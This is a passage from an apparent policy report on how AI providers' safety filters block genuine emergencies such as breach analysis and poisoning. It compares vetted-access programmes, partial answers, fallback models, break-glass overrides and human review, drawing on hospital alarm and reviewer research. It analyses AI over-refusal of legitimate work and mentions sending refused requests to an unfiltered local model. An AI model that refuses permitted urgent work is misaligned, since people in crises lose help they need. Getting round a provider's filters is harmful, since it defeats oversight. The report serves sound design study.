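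OpenAI's programme also grew. When GPT-5.5 was the main model, OpenAI's description of the programme mentioned malware analysis but not incident response. The company split the programme into Blue and Red when it launched GPT-5.6-Cyber, and Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Launches Two-Tier Security Access Program Alongside GPT 5.6 Cyber* lists incident response as part of Blue's work. By September, 2,000 organisations and workspaces had approval, according to OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026), in which the company also committed $1 billion in subsidised access, training and support for defenders with few resources, such as water utilities and community banks.

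Two thousand is small compared with the roughly 90,000 local governments in the United States alone, so the share of genuine responders with a credential was probably well below the 30% in the example. If it were 3%, and abusers held the credential as often as before, the likelihood ratio would be 100 and the odds would only be even. A government agreement that began in October should help, because OpenAI promises to approve every verified federal, state, local and tribal government body in the US for Daybreak Blue. A US town council can now get access it would have lacked in July, if it completes verification before an emergency.

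### Applying in the middle of an incident

None of these programmes reliably serves someone who first needs it during an emergency. Hugging Face cut off the attacker on Monday 13 July. If it had applied to Anthropic that day, a reply within two business days would have come by Wednesday. Its team finished the analysis with GLM-5.2 in hours. Approval would have covered only Opus and Sonnet models, not Fable.

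The technician would do no better today. Only an administrator can submit a hospital's application to Anthropic, which aims to make a decision or ask for more information within two days. On an Enterprise plan, an administrator must then assign the access to the right staff. OpenAI asks individuals for a physical security key, which is hard to buy in the middle of the night. Neither company advertises a faster queue for an organisation under attack.

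Prior approval doesn't guarantee access in an emergency either. Anthropic advises organisations to give Defense Access to security staff, developers and others who do related work, but not to "everyone else", which could include the only technician on shift. OpenAI leaves the looser filters off until somebody turns them on, and a change to an API project can take 15 minutes to take effect. OpenAI's troubleshooting page describes a 48-hour wait for individuals who have to recover an account with a saved recovery key. The wait protects the account from intruders, but an intruder is also a likely reason the owner was locked out. OpenAI also removed access from some individual Blue accounts after correcting a technical error in its verification process, and those users had to apply again. Both companies warn that approved users will still have some legitimate work blocked.

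OpenAI has twice admitted victims quickly. After attacks on US water systems, it offered the affected states and utilities Daybreak access, technical help and up to $1 million in credits, and their teams used this to check and repair systems while the water kept running. It also admitted Hugging Face, though OpenAI says Hugging Face had already begun containing and reconstructing the attack with open models when the two teams connected. These cases show that a provider can shorten the process when it wants to. But a dental practice with encrypted files can't count on the same treatment, because OpenAI made the offer itself in the first case, and its own models had carried out the attack in the second.

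Hiring somebody who already has access is more realistic, but the responder has to prepare in advance. Anthropic's standard approval covers only an organisation's own systems, so a security firm needs a second approval, which takes about a week, before its staff can use the looser filters for clients. OpenAI also bars members from using Daybreak for customers and directs them to a partner programme. And during the October surge in attacks, firms such as Sygnia were turning victims away.

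#### Who goes without

Small firms make up much of the group without a credential. Anthropic offers Defense Access to people who regularly do security work, and a shop with six employees has nobody who does. Even if the shop qualified, its owner would have to complete an application and maintain the security controls for an emergency that may never happen. Applying in advance takes little effort for a security company but relatively more for small firms, which are the least able to manage without help.

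Bystanders can't usefully apply to these programmes. The life sciences programme is for professionals, and neither cybersecurity programme is meant for medical questions. No authority issues a credential for being the parent of a child who has swallowed iron tablets, or for having a friend who has just taken an overdose. An identity document would be weak evidence anyway, since most poisoners could also produce one.

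People outside the United States face obstacles unrelated to their honesty. A hospital in Nairobi may be as easy to verify as one in Ohio and still have no credential to show. OpenAI doesn't offer Daybreak in every region. When Anthropic decides whether to approve an organisation, it considers the local legal environment and the risk that somebody could force the organisation to share its access. Governments can also remove access overnight, as when the US directive of June barred foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. O'Brien (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*, reported that OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol at first only to customers whom the US administration had approved.

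Some evidence takes only minutes to produce. Anthropic already asks applicants who use its models through a cloud provider to run a command to prove they administer the account. During an incident, a similar test could show that the user controls a long-established system. It wouldn't show that the malware came from that system, and an intruder with administrator rights could also pass it. A phone call to the hospital's switchboard, on a number the AI company looked up itself, would be harder to fake. Both checks would let a small firm or a foreign hospital offer stronger evidence than a typed claim, though neither would help the parent.

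## Responses between full help and refusal

The calculations so far have covered only full help and refusal. A third response can do less harm than either if it helps parents much more than it helps poisoners. This works even when the parent has no credential to show and the provider has no idea who is asking.

Take one emergency and 100 abusive requests that look alike. Suppose each abuser who gets help does 1 unit of harm, and refusing the emergency does 50. Refusing all 101 requests then costs 50, and answering them all costs 100. Now suppose the system gives everyone a partial answer. The person in the emergency loses 20% of the value of a full answer, and each abuser can do only 10% of the harm. The total cost is

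0.2 × 50 + 0.1 × 100 = 20.

In a 1970 paper on pattern recognition, C. K. Chow worked out when a machine that sorts items into classes should decline to decide and hand an item over for special treatment, such as a check by a person. If a wrong decision counts as a loss of 1 and handing over counts as a loss of t, the machine should hand over any item for which its best guess has more than a t chance of being wrong. With two classes, the best guess has at most a 0.5 chance of being wrong, so the machine never uses this "reject option" if t is 0.5 or more.

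The cost of a partial answer, unlike Chow's t, depends on who receives it. Let a be the share of a full answer's value that the person in the emergency loses, and b the share of the harm that abusers can still do. Let r be the harm from refusing the emergencies divided by the harm from helping all the abusers, which is 50/100 = 0.5 here. The partial answer is the best of the three responses when

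b / (1 − a) < r < (1 − b) / a.

In the example the limits are 0.125 and 4.5, so the partial answer is best when refusing to help in the emergency does between 12.5 and 450 units of harm. The system should refuse if the harm is below that range and help in full if it is above.

The range disappears if a + b is 1 or more. A system that gave full answers to a random 30% of requests would have an a of 0.7 and a b of 0.3, which add up to exactly 1. A partial answer is therefore worth having only if it beats a lottery, which means it must keep more of its value for the victim than for the abuser. (Chow's limit of 0.5 is the case where a and b both equal t.)

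Abusers can also reduce the partial answer's advantage by combining several partial answers. If that raised b to 40%, the total harm from the partial answer would be 50, the same as from refusing. The advantage also depends on r. In the original worked example, refusing an emergency was only as bad as helping one abuser, so r was 0.01. The total harm is then 1 from refusing and 10.2 from the partial answer, so the system should refuse unless it has a response that enables less than 0.8% of the abuse-related harm that full help would.

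| Response | What the person in an emergency gets | How soon | What an abuser gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial answer | Explanation and next steps, without operational details | Seconds | The general part, and more by combining answers |
| Weaker model | A full but poorer answer, or a second refusal | Seconds | Only what the weaker model would have answered anyway |
| Basic safety information | A phone number and first steps | At once | Almost nothing |
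| Clarifying question | A chance to explain | A minute or more | A chance to lie |
| Human review | Possibly a full answer | Minutes to days | Nothing, unless the reviewer is fooled |
| Break-glass access | A full answer | Seconds | A full answer, at the risk of punishment |

### Partial answers

OpenAI has trained models to give partial answers since GPT-5, using a method it calls safe-completion. The older method taught a model to judge the request and then either comply or refuse. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) illustrates the problem with the older method using two requests to OpenAI's o3 for the same figures for igniting fireworks material from a distance. The model supplied everything when the request read like a technical exercise, but refused when it began "Tell me how to light a pyrogen at a distance".

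Under the new method, the model first learns to choose between a direct answer, general guidance without operational detail, and a refusal with a short reason and some alternatives. A second stage of training scores each answer:

reward = helpfulness × safety,

with both factors between 0 and 1. Suppose a detailed answer scores 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.3 for safety, while a more general one scores 0.6 and 1. Their rewards are 0.27 and 0.6, so training favours the general answer. A bare refusal is safe but earns little, because it helps nobody.

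The best-controlled test compared two versions of a model that differed only in this part of their training. Human reviewers assessed answers to 2,000 real ChatGPT prompts about illicit behaviour. They rated 90% of the new version's answers safe, compared with 87% of the refusal-trained version's, and found the new version more helpful in 53% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%. On 620 prompts related to biological risk, the two versions were equally safe, and the new one scored about half a point higher for helpfulness on a four-point scale. Yuan and colleagues also compared GPT-5 with o3. Among the unsafe biology answers, 14.7% of GPT-5's and 42.7% of o3's could do moderate or serious harm, but these two models differ in much more than safety training.

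This is good evidence that partial answers can lower b without making the average user worse off. It is weaker evidence about a in an emergency, because the study doesn't report separate results for urgent requests and the reward has no term for urgency. The helpfulness scale is also generous, giving an answer that offers only general safety education a 2, one point more than a bare refusal, though the hospital technician might find both equally useless. The largest gain in the controlled test, more than one point, was on malicious prompts.

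Some legitimate users get less help than before. o3 had answered the request for fireworks figures, but GPT-5 withheld them. It recommended the manufacturer's data sheets and a licensed professional, and offered to draft a checklist of questions for suppliers. This is probably the right tradeoff, but someone who needed the figures for a display that evening would have preferred o3's answer.

This kind of training can't help if a separate filter stops the request first, as happened with most of GPT-5.5's false blocks in Wintermute and colleagues' biology tests.

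Later work has tried to improve refusals without retraining the model. *ALTSTEER* (2026) does not change which requests the model refuses, but steers its refusals towards an explanation and constructive alternatives. An earlier method it discusses, SafeSteer, adjusts the model's internal activity to produce safe content instead of a refusal. Because ALTSTEER keeps the same refusals, b should stay close to zero, so the benefit in an emergency depends on how good the alternatives are.

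A good partial answer gives the victim something the attacker doesn't need. The system can tell the technician which passwords the script collects, which machines it contacts and how to isolate the server, without producing a clean, working copy of the code. If the task is to decode stolen traffic, it could list which credentials the traffic contains without printing their values. The names are enough for a responder to revoke the credentials but not for a thief to log in. The dose that calls for medical advice is far below the lethal dose, so the system can tell the parent that the missing tablets already justify a call, without saying what the lethal dose is.

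Some tasks can't be split this way. If the responder has to see exactly how an exploit works to fix the vulnerability, any useful answer will include details that an attacker could also use.

### A weaker model

Fallback has an advantage over partial answers when the weaker model is already sold to the public with the same filter it uses in the fallback. An abuser could have asked that model directly, so fallback gives them nothing new and b is zero.

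Suppose the weaker model helps half the time, and its help is worth 80% of the stronger model's. The person in the emergency then gets 40% of the value on average and loses 60%. In the example with 100 abusers, the total loss is 30, which is worse than the partial answer's 20 but still better than refusing.

As the fallback, Opus nearly always answers health questions but is much less likely to answer requests for work like Hugging Face's. A provider that wants fallback to work in emergencies should choose a second model whose filter permits defensive work, even if another model is more capable. The provider should also make the switch automatic in apps that other developers build on the model, because the users of those apps can't set up a fallback themselves.

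### Information that nobody needs to withhold

Telling someone to call an ambulance can help in an emergency and gives an abuser nothing useful. It is therefore better than a bare refusal no matter how rare emergencies are compared with abuse, even when they are so rare that any more detailed answer would be worse than refusing.

Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, requires Claude to point users to emergency services or give basic safety information whenever life is at risk, even if a company building on Claude has restricted what it discusses. It also requires Claude to tell users what it can't help with, so that they can look elsewhere. The constitution is a general statement of how Claude should behave and is separate from the rules used to train Anthropic's weapons classifiers.

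The constitution guides the model, however, and a classifier can block a request before the model writes anything. To keep the promise in those cases, the provider has to put the information in the block notice. A fixed notice is fast and can't leak anything, but it has to suit the country and the danger. For example, the US poison centre number, 1-800-222-1222, is answered at any hour but wouldn't help a parent in Kenya.

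A phone number helps the hospital technician less than it helps the parent. The technician might get the number of a national cybersecurity agency and advice to disconnect the server from the network but leave it switched on, which preserves the evidence in its memory. That is much better than nothing, but someone still needs to analyse the script.

### Asking the user, or asking a reviewer

Asking a clarifying question takes a minute, but the answers are mostly claims that anyone can type. Suppose the system asks what has happened, gives full help to those who answer convincingly, and refuses the rest. If 90% of people in emergencies pass and 30% of abusers do, the harm in the example is 0.1 × 50 + 0.3 × 100 = 35, compared with 50 for refusing everyone. Once abusers learn what to say and 90% of them pass, the harm rises to 95, which is worse than refusing everyone.

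Clarifying questions are more useful for choosing what help to give than for deciding whether to help. If a child may have swallowed tablets, the child's weight and the time since the tablets went missing change the advice, and a poisoner who invents these details still gets advice on saving a child. The system should give the urgent advice first and then ask. Questions also work only if the recipient can answer them. Hugging Face used AI agents to work through its log, and an agent that expects an analysis but receives a question may record a failure.

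Human review is the closest match to what Chow had in mind. Reviewers can do things a classifier can't, such as phone the hospital's switchboard, but if they only reread the request, they face the same odds of 1:100. The worked example's filter stops about 12,500 requests per million. At five minutes each, reviewing them would take more than 1,000 hours to find six blocked emergencies, and reviewers who see mostly false alarms become slower and less careful. If the filter flagged 0.05% of requests, reviewing them would take about 42 hours. Review is therefore feasible behind a narrow filter for emergencies that last hours, like the analysis of a breach, but it is too slow for a poisoning.

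### Break-glass access in hospitals

Hospitals solved a similar problem by letting staff override the limits on who can see patient records. A records system normally shows a patient's file only to those treating the patient, but a patient may arrive unconscious in a department that has never treated them and so can't open the file. *Access Control in Healthcare Information Systems* (2009), Lillian Røstad's doctoral thesis, argues that care is too unpredictable for strict rules to cover and that in a crisis, getting the information matters more than privacy. Staff therefore get an override called "break the glass", after the glass over a fire alarm.

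The US privacy and security rules known as HIPAA require hospitals to have procedures for obtaining necessary electronic health records during an emergency. The text of the rule, eCFR's *§ 164.312 Technical safeguards*, marks these procedures "Required", but marks encryption of stored records only "Addressable", which allows a reasonable alternative. It doesn't prescribe an override button or any other particular method. It also requires hospitals to give every user a unique identity, check that users are who they claim to be, and record and examine activity in their systems. These safeguards make an override tolerable because the hospital can tell who used it.

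*Log Analysis of Human Computer Interactions Regarding Break The Glass Accesses*, by Ferreira, Farinha and colleagues, examines an override mechanism at a large hospital in Porto. Portuguese law restricts genetic reports to specialists. From May 2009, anyone else who tried to open one saw a window that explained the law and the possible consequences. To continue, they had to say that they belonged to the authorised group or that the matter was urgent, or write another reason. The system logged everything, and the hospital could check the reasons later.

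By the end of 2012, staff outside the group had made 5,608 attempts. They went ahead in 3,071 (55%) and gave up in the other 45%. The warning seems to have stopped some idle looking, but probably less than the 45% suggests, because most of those who gave up closed the browser and some may have tried again. Staff gave urgency as the reason for 40% of the overrides. In about half of the reasons they wrote themselves, staff said they were the patient's doctor and had ordered the test, which suggests a badly drawn-up list of authorised people rather than an emergency.

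The override had become the usual way to open reports. Authorised specialists opened reports 567 times in the same period, so 84% of all successful accesses were overrides. The three people who used it most gave the same reason almost every time. One chose "urgency" for 134 of 137 overrides.

Rostad and Edsberg (2006), in *A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems*, had found the same thing on a larger scale. They studied the logs of a hospital records system with several kinds of exception and concluded that staff used them too often and too widely for them to count as exceptions. According to the Norwegian figures summarised by Yeng, Nweke and colleagues (2021) in *Artificial Intelligence–Based Framework for Analyzing Health Care Staff Security Practice*, staff had opened about half of roughly 100,000 patient records by authorising themselves, and about 45% of users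 had done so.

According to Rostad and Edsberg, nobody could audit the override log because it was too large and many of the reasons recorded in it came from a fixed menu or gave no useful information. Later Norwegian guidance, *Fact sheet 14 Access control*, tells organisations to document the justification for each self-granted access and follow up every one as a departure from procedure. A hospital can do this when there are ten overrides a week, but not when staff use overrides to open half its records.

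Software can reduce the number of patient-record accesses that people have to review. Fabbri and LeFevre, in *Explanation-Based Auditing* (2011), report that the University of Michigan Health System logged more than 4 million record accesses in a single week. Their method looks for an innocent explanation for each access, such as an appointment between the patient and the doctor, and leaves only the unexplained ones for people to examine. According to *Adoption and Effectiveness of AI-Based Anomaly Detection for Cross Provider Health Data* (2026), such explanations could cover over 94% of accesses. At Michigan's volume, that could still leave as many as 240,000 a week to examine.

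Follow-up works well when it happens. *Effectiveness of Email Warning on Reducing Hospital Employees’ Unauthorized Access* (Jiang, Culbertson and Bai, 2022) tracked 444 hospital employees whom a monitoring system had caught looking at records without permission. About half got a warning email the same night. Within the seven-month study, 2% of those warned did it again, compared with 40% of the rest. The employees were snooping rather than overriding a block in an emergency, and Culbertson's company sells such monitoring, but the difference is too large to dismiss.

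People also use overrides more when the normal route is slow. Nurses can override the locked cabinets that dispense medicines on hospital wards, and *Benefits and challenges associated with implementation and ongoing use*, a review of research on the cabinets, describes frequent non-urgent overrides. Queues encourage these overrides, and prompt prescriptions reduce the need for them. The reasons staff give for overrides are therefore useful even when nobody is misbehaving, because they show which ordinary rule to fix.

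### What carries over to AI services

The threat of a later review won't deter anonymous chatbot users from misusing an emergency button, so giving everyone break-glass access would soon amount to having no filter. Hospital staff are also mostly honest, whereas the example has 100 abusers for each emergency.

Neither a hospital records system nor an AI model can take back information it has shown. A nurse who improperly opens a record usually harms one patient, and the warning emails worked by preventing a second look. But if an AI model gives someone a working exploit or a method of poisoning, the first answer can be enough to cause all the harm, so reviewing the override the next morning can be too late.

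Break-glass access makes more sense for an organisation whose staff have named accounts and whose identity the provider has already checked. The technician could press a button that permits malware analysis for a few hours but still blocks requests to write new attacks. *An Extended Consent-Based Access Control Framework* (2026) proposes something similar for health records, where each override produces a signed digital token that fixes what the user may see and when the permission expires. An intruder with the technician's password could also press the button. An automatic phone call to the hospital's security contact would at least reveal that someone had pressed it. Email would be a poor substitute because the intruder might be reading it.

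Even there, the override would fail unless the provider first reduced the number of ordinary requests the filter blocks. In the worked example, the filter blocks about 11,700 ordinary requests for every six emergencies. If just one in 100 of the users who made those ordinary requests pressed the button, their overrides would outnumber the genuine ones by about 20 to 1, and the log would soon look like the Norwegian hospital's.

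### A local model as a precaution

An organisation can also keep an open-weight model that it runs itself, so that it doesn't depend on the provider's decision. Hugging Face recommended this after its breach, and noted that it also meant the attacker's data and the stolen credentials in it never left the company's machines. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* adds that a team whose emergency plan relies on a commercial model should test that model on real malicious material beforehand. The local model needs the same test. The team could run it on the log of an old incident, where they already know what the attacker took, to see whether it answers and whether the answer is right.

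Cisco Talos describes several ways for security teams to get access to a model without a provider's filters. Owning the hardware gives the most control, but buying the processors can take months and few teams have people who can run them. In the comments on Hugging Face's disclosure, one reader asked whether a small organisation would need a server with eight high-end processors, and another replied that four desktop machines would do, so even informed people disagree about the price. Renting managed capacity avoids the need to buy hardware, but dedicated capacity is often scarce and shared systems may bring back the provider's filters. A team can also use a hosted model for daily work and have software send refused requests to a smaller local one, but it then has to maintain both. The most speculative idea is for an industry to share a model. Its members would have to agree on rules for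 using it, and they would all need it at once if the whole industry were attacked.

None of this suits the six-person shop. It would also serve the parent badly, because they need a phone number more than a small model's answer about iron poisoning.

Attackers can download open models, which weakens the case for the filter. Andrew Ng, the founder of DeepLearning.AI, argues in *When Guardrails Go Wrong* that the Hugging Face breach shows open models make defence easier. Ng is campaigning against limits on such models, and one incident in which both sides used AI can't show which side gains more. Still, the availability of open models changes the calculation in the example. If four-fifths of the abusers could do the same harm with an open model, a hosted model that helped them all would add 20 units of harm instead of 100. Refusing the emergency would still cause 50, so full help would become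 better than refusal.

If most defenders had a local model ready, a refusal would harm them less. If the average harm fell from 50 to 10, refusing would again be better than full help, and the partial answer, at 0.2 × 10 + 0.1 × 20 = 4, would be better than either. The filter is fully useful only for abilities that no open model has, and in those cases a defender's local model can't replace the one that refused.

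## What too many false alarms do to reviewers and users

People often propose human review to fix a filter's mistakes, but in the worked example reviewers would have to read about 12,500 blocked requests to find six emergencies. Nurses, airport screeners and air traffic controllers also have to notice a few important events among many meaningless signals, and researchers have measured how well they do it. A false block corresponds to a false alarm in those studies.

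### Alarms in hospitals

*Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (Drew, Harris and colleagues, 2014) reports every alarm from the bedside monitors in five adult intensive care units in San Francisco during March 2013. The monitors of 461 patients produced 2,558,760 alarms. Most appeared only as text on a screen, but 381,560 made a sound, which is 187 per bed per day, or about one every eight minutes.

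Four nurse scientists then checked 12,671 alarms for abnormal heart rhythms against the recorded signals and the patients' notes, and judged 88.8% of them false. Many of the true alarms didn't need action either. In 93% of the 168 true alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a fast and potentially deadly rhythm, the rhythm ended too soon to need treatment.

Alarm fatigue is a slower or weaker response to alarms after many false ones. Drew and colleagues counted alarms but did not measure how nurses responded to them. Bonafide and colleagues (2015) filmed nurses in a children's hospital and found that the more needless alarms a nurse had heard in the previous two hours, the longer the nurse took to respond to the next one. This correlation fits alarm fatigue, though nurses whose patients set off many alarms may be slow for other reasons.

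In 2010 a patient's heart stopped at a well-known US hospital after several low-heart-rate alarms. Drew and colleagues report that nobody working on the unit recalled hearing them, and that federal investigators named alarm fatigue as a contributing cause of the death. The Joint Commission (2013), which accredits US hospitals, later issued an alert about such cases. Its database held 98 alarm-related events from January 2009 to June 2012, which ECRI, a patient-safety organisation, lists as 80 deaths, 13 permanent injuries and five cases of extra care or a longer stay. A US Food and Drug Administration database held 566 more deaths, which Becker's ASC's *Joint Commission Issues Alert on Medical Device Alarm Safety* dates to 2005–2010.

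These totals are probably too low because hospitals under-report such events, but they also include deaths that had nothing to do with fatigue. The Joint Commission's *Sentinel Event Alert 50* mentions devices that sound alike and default settings that nobody changed, either of which can cause a death even when the nurse is alert.

When doctors order drugs electronically, the software warns them about dangerous doses or combinations, and they can override the warnings. A research review by Van der Sijs and colleagues (2006) found that doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of safety warnings. Rates have stayed high since. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* found that doctors at one hospital overrode 92% of 7,098 drug interaction warnings, and it cites recent studies elsewhere with rates of 91%, 94% and 96%.

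A doctor who overrides an alert may know about the interaction and have good reason to accept it. In *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020) therefore set out to review both how common overrides were and whether they were appropriate. The 92% figure is good evidence that the software interrupts doctors too often, but much weaker evidence that patients come to harm.

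### Why people stop responding

People may learn how reliable an alarm is and respond accordingly. Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) gave volunteers a demanding task and interrupted them with alarms, some of which were false. About 90% of the volunteers matched their response rate to the share of real alarms, answering about half when half were real. The rest answered nearly all or nearly none.

Matching, or answering the same share of alarms as turn out to be real, feels fair but works badly. Suppose 75% of alarms are real and both kinds of mistake are equally bad. Someone who answers every alarm is right 75% of the time, while someone who answers a random 75% of them is right only 62.5% of the time (0.75² + 0.25²). Matching is more dangerous when most alarms are false. If 88.8% are false, a nurse who matched by choosing at random would answer only about 11% of the real alarms. Real nurses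 do better because they can glance at the patient.

In the experiments described in Shlomo Breznitz's book *Cry Wolf* (1984), volunteers expecting an electric shock learned that it had been called off, then received a second warning. They reacted less strongly the second time. A single false alarm can therefore weaken people's response to the next warning, before they can estimate how often the alarms are false. This could make the damage harder to repair. People who match their response rate to the alarms' accuracy should respond more once the alarms improve, but people who have stopped believing them may not be paying enough attention to notice the improvement.

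### The dispute over crying wolf

In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, student pilots did a task similar to flying while an alert warned them about nearby aircraft. As the alert gave more false alarms, they complied with it less and got better at the flying task, because ignoring a poor alert freed them to do more useful work.

*Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009) found no sign that false alerts taught working controllers to ignore true ones. The study examined radar tracks around 497 alerts from real air traffic, each warning that two aircraft might come too close. Of these alerts, 47% were false. Facilities with more false alerts did not have more ignored alerts or late responses, nor did more aircraft get too close to each other. Controllers had often changed an aircraft's course before the alert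 sounded.

Controllers most likely stayed attentive because they were watching the aircraft anyway. They could check each alert against the radar, so they could dismiss false ones quickly and often already knew about the real conflicts. A false-alert rate of 47% is also low compared with rates found elsewhere. Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008), in *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, estimated that 62% of conflict alerts in US en-route centres were a nuisance, as were 91% of warnings about aircraft flying too low. In West African airspace, experts judged 313 of 315 conflict alerts false, according to *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers’ situation awareness* (2024). The result from Wickens and colleagues doesn't show that controllers would stay attentive at rates that high.

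Someone who reviews blocked AI requests usually has little besides the text that the filter scored, so their position is more like the student pilot's than the air traffic controller's. If the provider also gave reviewers the account's history, or let them phone the hospital, they could check the filter's alarms against other information, much as a controller can with a radar screen. The more reassuring result would then be a better guide to how false alarms affect them.

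### Rare targets

People also miss rare things when they are looking carefully and want to find them. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked volunteers to search for tools in cluttered images, somewhat like X-rays of luggage. The volunteers missed a larger share of the tools as tools became rarer, which is called the prevalence effect. The table compares their results with the theory from the start of this report's calculations, assuming a d' of 3 and treating misses and false alarms as equally bad.

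| Images that contain a target | Targets missed by volunteers | Targets missed by an ideal observer with equal costs |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7% | 7% |
| 10% | 16% | 22% |
| 1% | 30% | 51% |

The ideal observer also misses more targets when they are rare, because a doubtful shape is then probably not a tool. If both mistakes were equally bad, the volunteers' 30% miss rate would be too low. The prevalence effect is a problem because a missed bomb is far worse than an unnecessary bag search. If a miss is 100 times as bad, the ideal observer's threshold at 1% prevalence is almost exactly what it would be at 50% with equally bad mistakes, and its miss rate is 7%, which makes the volunteers' 30% much too high.

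Some of these misses happen because searchers get used to answering "nothing there" and answer too fast. They can catch these mistakes if they are allowed to correct their last answer. But experts also miss rare targets in real work. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) mixed 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into a hospital's normal screening over nine months. Radiologists missed 30% of the cancers there, but only 12% of the same cancers when half of the images in a session showed one. Scientific American's *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers* suggests rarity may account for about half of the cancers missed in screening, and adds that telling yourself to try harder has little effect.

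People can miss a much larger share of targets that are rarer still. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes data from a game in which players screen luggage for 78 kinds of illegal item. Players spotted 92% of items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. The 92% rate is much better than Wolfe's result at 1%, so exact rates don't carry over from one task to another.

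#### The reviewer's rare target

Emergencies make up about 0.05% of the worked example's blocked requests, which puts them well within the game's rarest group. However, a reviewer only needs to see that a request is legitimate, not that it is an emergency. Most of the 11,700 ordinary requests are probably easy to release, but the requests that look like attacks are harder to judge. Without the ordinary requests, 768 abusive requests and six emergencies remain, so fewer than one in 100 of these is legitimate.

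At the 30% miss rate in Wolfe's table, reviewers would rescue about four of the six. This estimate is optimistic, because anyone who looks carefully at an X-ray can see a wrench in it, but the technician's file may contain nothing that distinguishes it from the criminal's, however carefully a reviewer reads it.

Rarity may not make reviewers too strict. Levari and colleagues (2018) showed people dots ranging from purple to blue and asked them to pick out the blue ones. When blue dots became rare, people widened the category and began to call purple dots blue. Lyu and colleagues (2021) found that people who were told after each answer whether they were right became stricter as targets became rarer, while people who weren't told became more lenient. Cox (2026), in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, addresses the same contrast in visual search.

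Reviewers of blocked requests seldom learn whether someone they turned away was really in trouble, so they might start to accept weaker and weaker signs of an emergency. That would help the technician but also let more attackers through. But reviewers whose managers correct them only for releasing abuse would probably become stricter, because they get feedback on only one kind of mistake. How a company trains and corrects its reviewers may matter more than how many it hires.

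### Fewer alarms, and practice at finding them

Whalen and colleagues (2014) changed the heart-monitor settings on a unit at Boston Medical Center, partly by replacing warnings that reset themselves with alarms that a nurse had to deal with. Audible alarms fell by 89%, and the team reported no harm from missed events. This is encouraging, but the study only compared one unit before and after the change. Missed events that harm a patient are rare, so a few weeks without one can't rule out a small increase.

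Drew and colleagues recommend similar changes. A monitor should use all of its heart-signal leads before it sounds an alarm that the heart has stopped, and should sound an alarm for atrial fibrillation only when it starts and ends. An AI filter could likewise group hundreds of flags from one attack log into a single event for a reviewer to assess.

Cutting ordinary false blocks would shorten the reviewers' queue and give them more time for each case, but genuine emergencies would still be rare among the requests that look like attacks. Wolfe and colleagues (2007) found a partial remedy for the effects of such rarity. Telling searchers to be careful did little, but short bursts of practice with frequent targets and full feedback helped them keep a sensible threshold when targets became rare again. Reviewers could similarly start each shift with a batch of old cases in which half were real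 emergencies. The practice cases would have to include the kind of evidence that distinguishes emergencies from attacks, or reviewers would only learn to release more of both.

### Moderators and appeals in 2025 and 2026

Security analysts spend their days reviewing alerts, most of which reveal no threat. Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022) interviewed and surveyed analysts, who attributed many of their false positives to "benign triggers". In these cases, the alert correctly detects suspicious behaviour, but the behaviour has a legitimate reason, such as an administrator running a tool that attackers often use. Analysts resolve these alerts with their knowledge of the organisation rather than by studying them for longer. An emergency request that looks like abuse is also a benign trigger.

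Social media companies review far more decisions than AI companies do. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, users can challenge a platform's moderation decisions. Pingen (2026) reports in *Two Years of the Digital Services Act* that platforms reversed about 30% of the 165 million decisions that people contested internally. Appeals Centre Europe, an independent body, covers nearly 600 cases in its *Transparency Report* (2026) in which a platform had removed a post and supplied it for review. The centre disagreed with the platform in 52% of them. This suggests that a fresh reader often reaches a different conclusion from the same post, but half of all removals are not necessarily wrong, because people dispute the decisions they think are worst.

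The centre took 65 days on average, which is far too long for an emergency. Users also sent it more than 14,000 requests about suspended accounts, of which more than 5,000 were within its remit. Platforms so rarely provided the relevant content that the centre could decide fewer than 150 on their merits. It overturned the suspension in 35% of those.

Human review doesn't always correct a mistaken ban. The BBC's *Angry, confused and worried about police* (2025) reports that Instagram banned a former teacher from London in May 2025, accusing him of breaking its rules on child sexual exploitation. The BBC understands that a human moderator reviewed the case in June and confirmed the ban. Instagram apologized and restored his account at the end of July, then banned him again within hours of the BBC's questions.

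Engadget's *Even Meta's Oversight Board thinks its rules for banning accounts are baffling* reports that the board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, received more than 750 public comments on a case about a disabled account. Many commenters believed that no human had considered their appeals, though users usually can't see who reviewed them. In its June decision on the case, the Oversight Board (2026) called for appeals in which users can give written reasons and for human reviewers to take edge cases first. Both changes fit the evidence on rare targets, because written reasons give reviewers information that the original decision lacked, and prioritizing edge cases makes mistakes more common among the appeals people read.

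#### Appeals to an AI company

Anthropic publishes similar counts for banned accounts. Its *Platform Security* (2025) lists 1.1 million bans, 36,000 appeals and 1,500 successful appeals for the second half of 2024. *Anthropic bans can hit teams, APIs and billing separately* relays the figures for the same period a year later as 1.45 million, 52,000 and 1,700. About 4% of appeals succeeded in the first period and about 3% in the second, compared with 30% on the EU platforms.

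The published counts fit three explanations. Anthropic's bans might be much more accurate, most appeals might come from abusers with nothing to lose by trying, or reviewers who reject 97 appeals in 100 might overlook some of the valid ones. If reviewers missed 30% of the wrongful bans, the 52,000 appeals would have included about 2,400 of them instead of 1,700.

Reviewers' workload has probably grown since. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) reports 11.4 million bans for the first half of 2026, nearly eight times as many as in the previous six months. If people appealed at the same rate, reviewers would have had about 2,300 appeals a day. The true number could be much lower, since people who open accounts in bulk may open new ones instead of appealing.

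### The father whose photographs Google flagged

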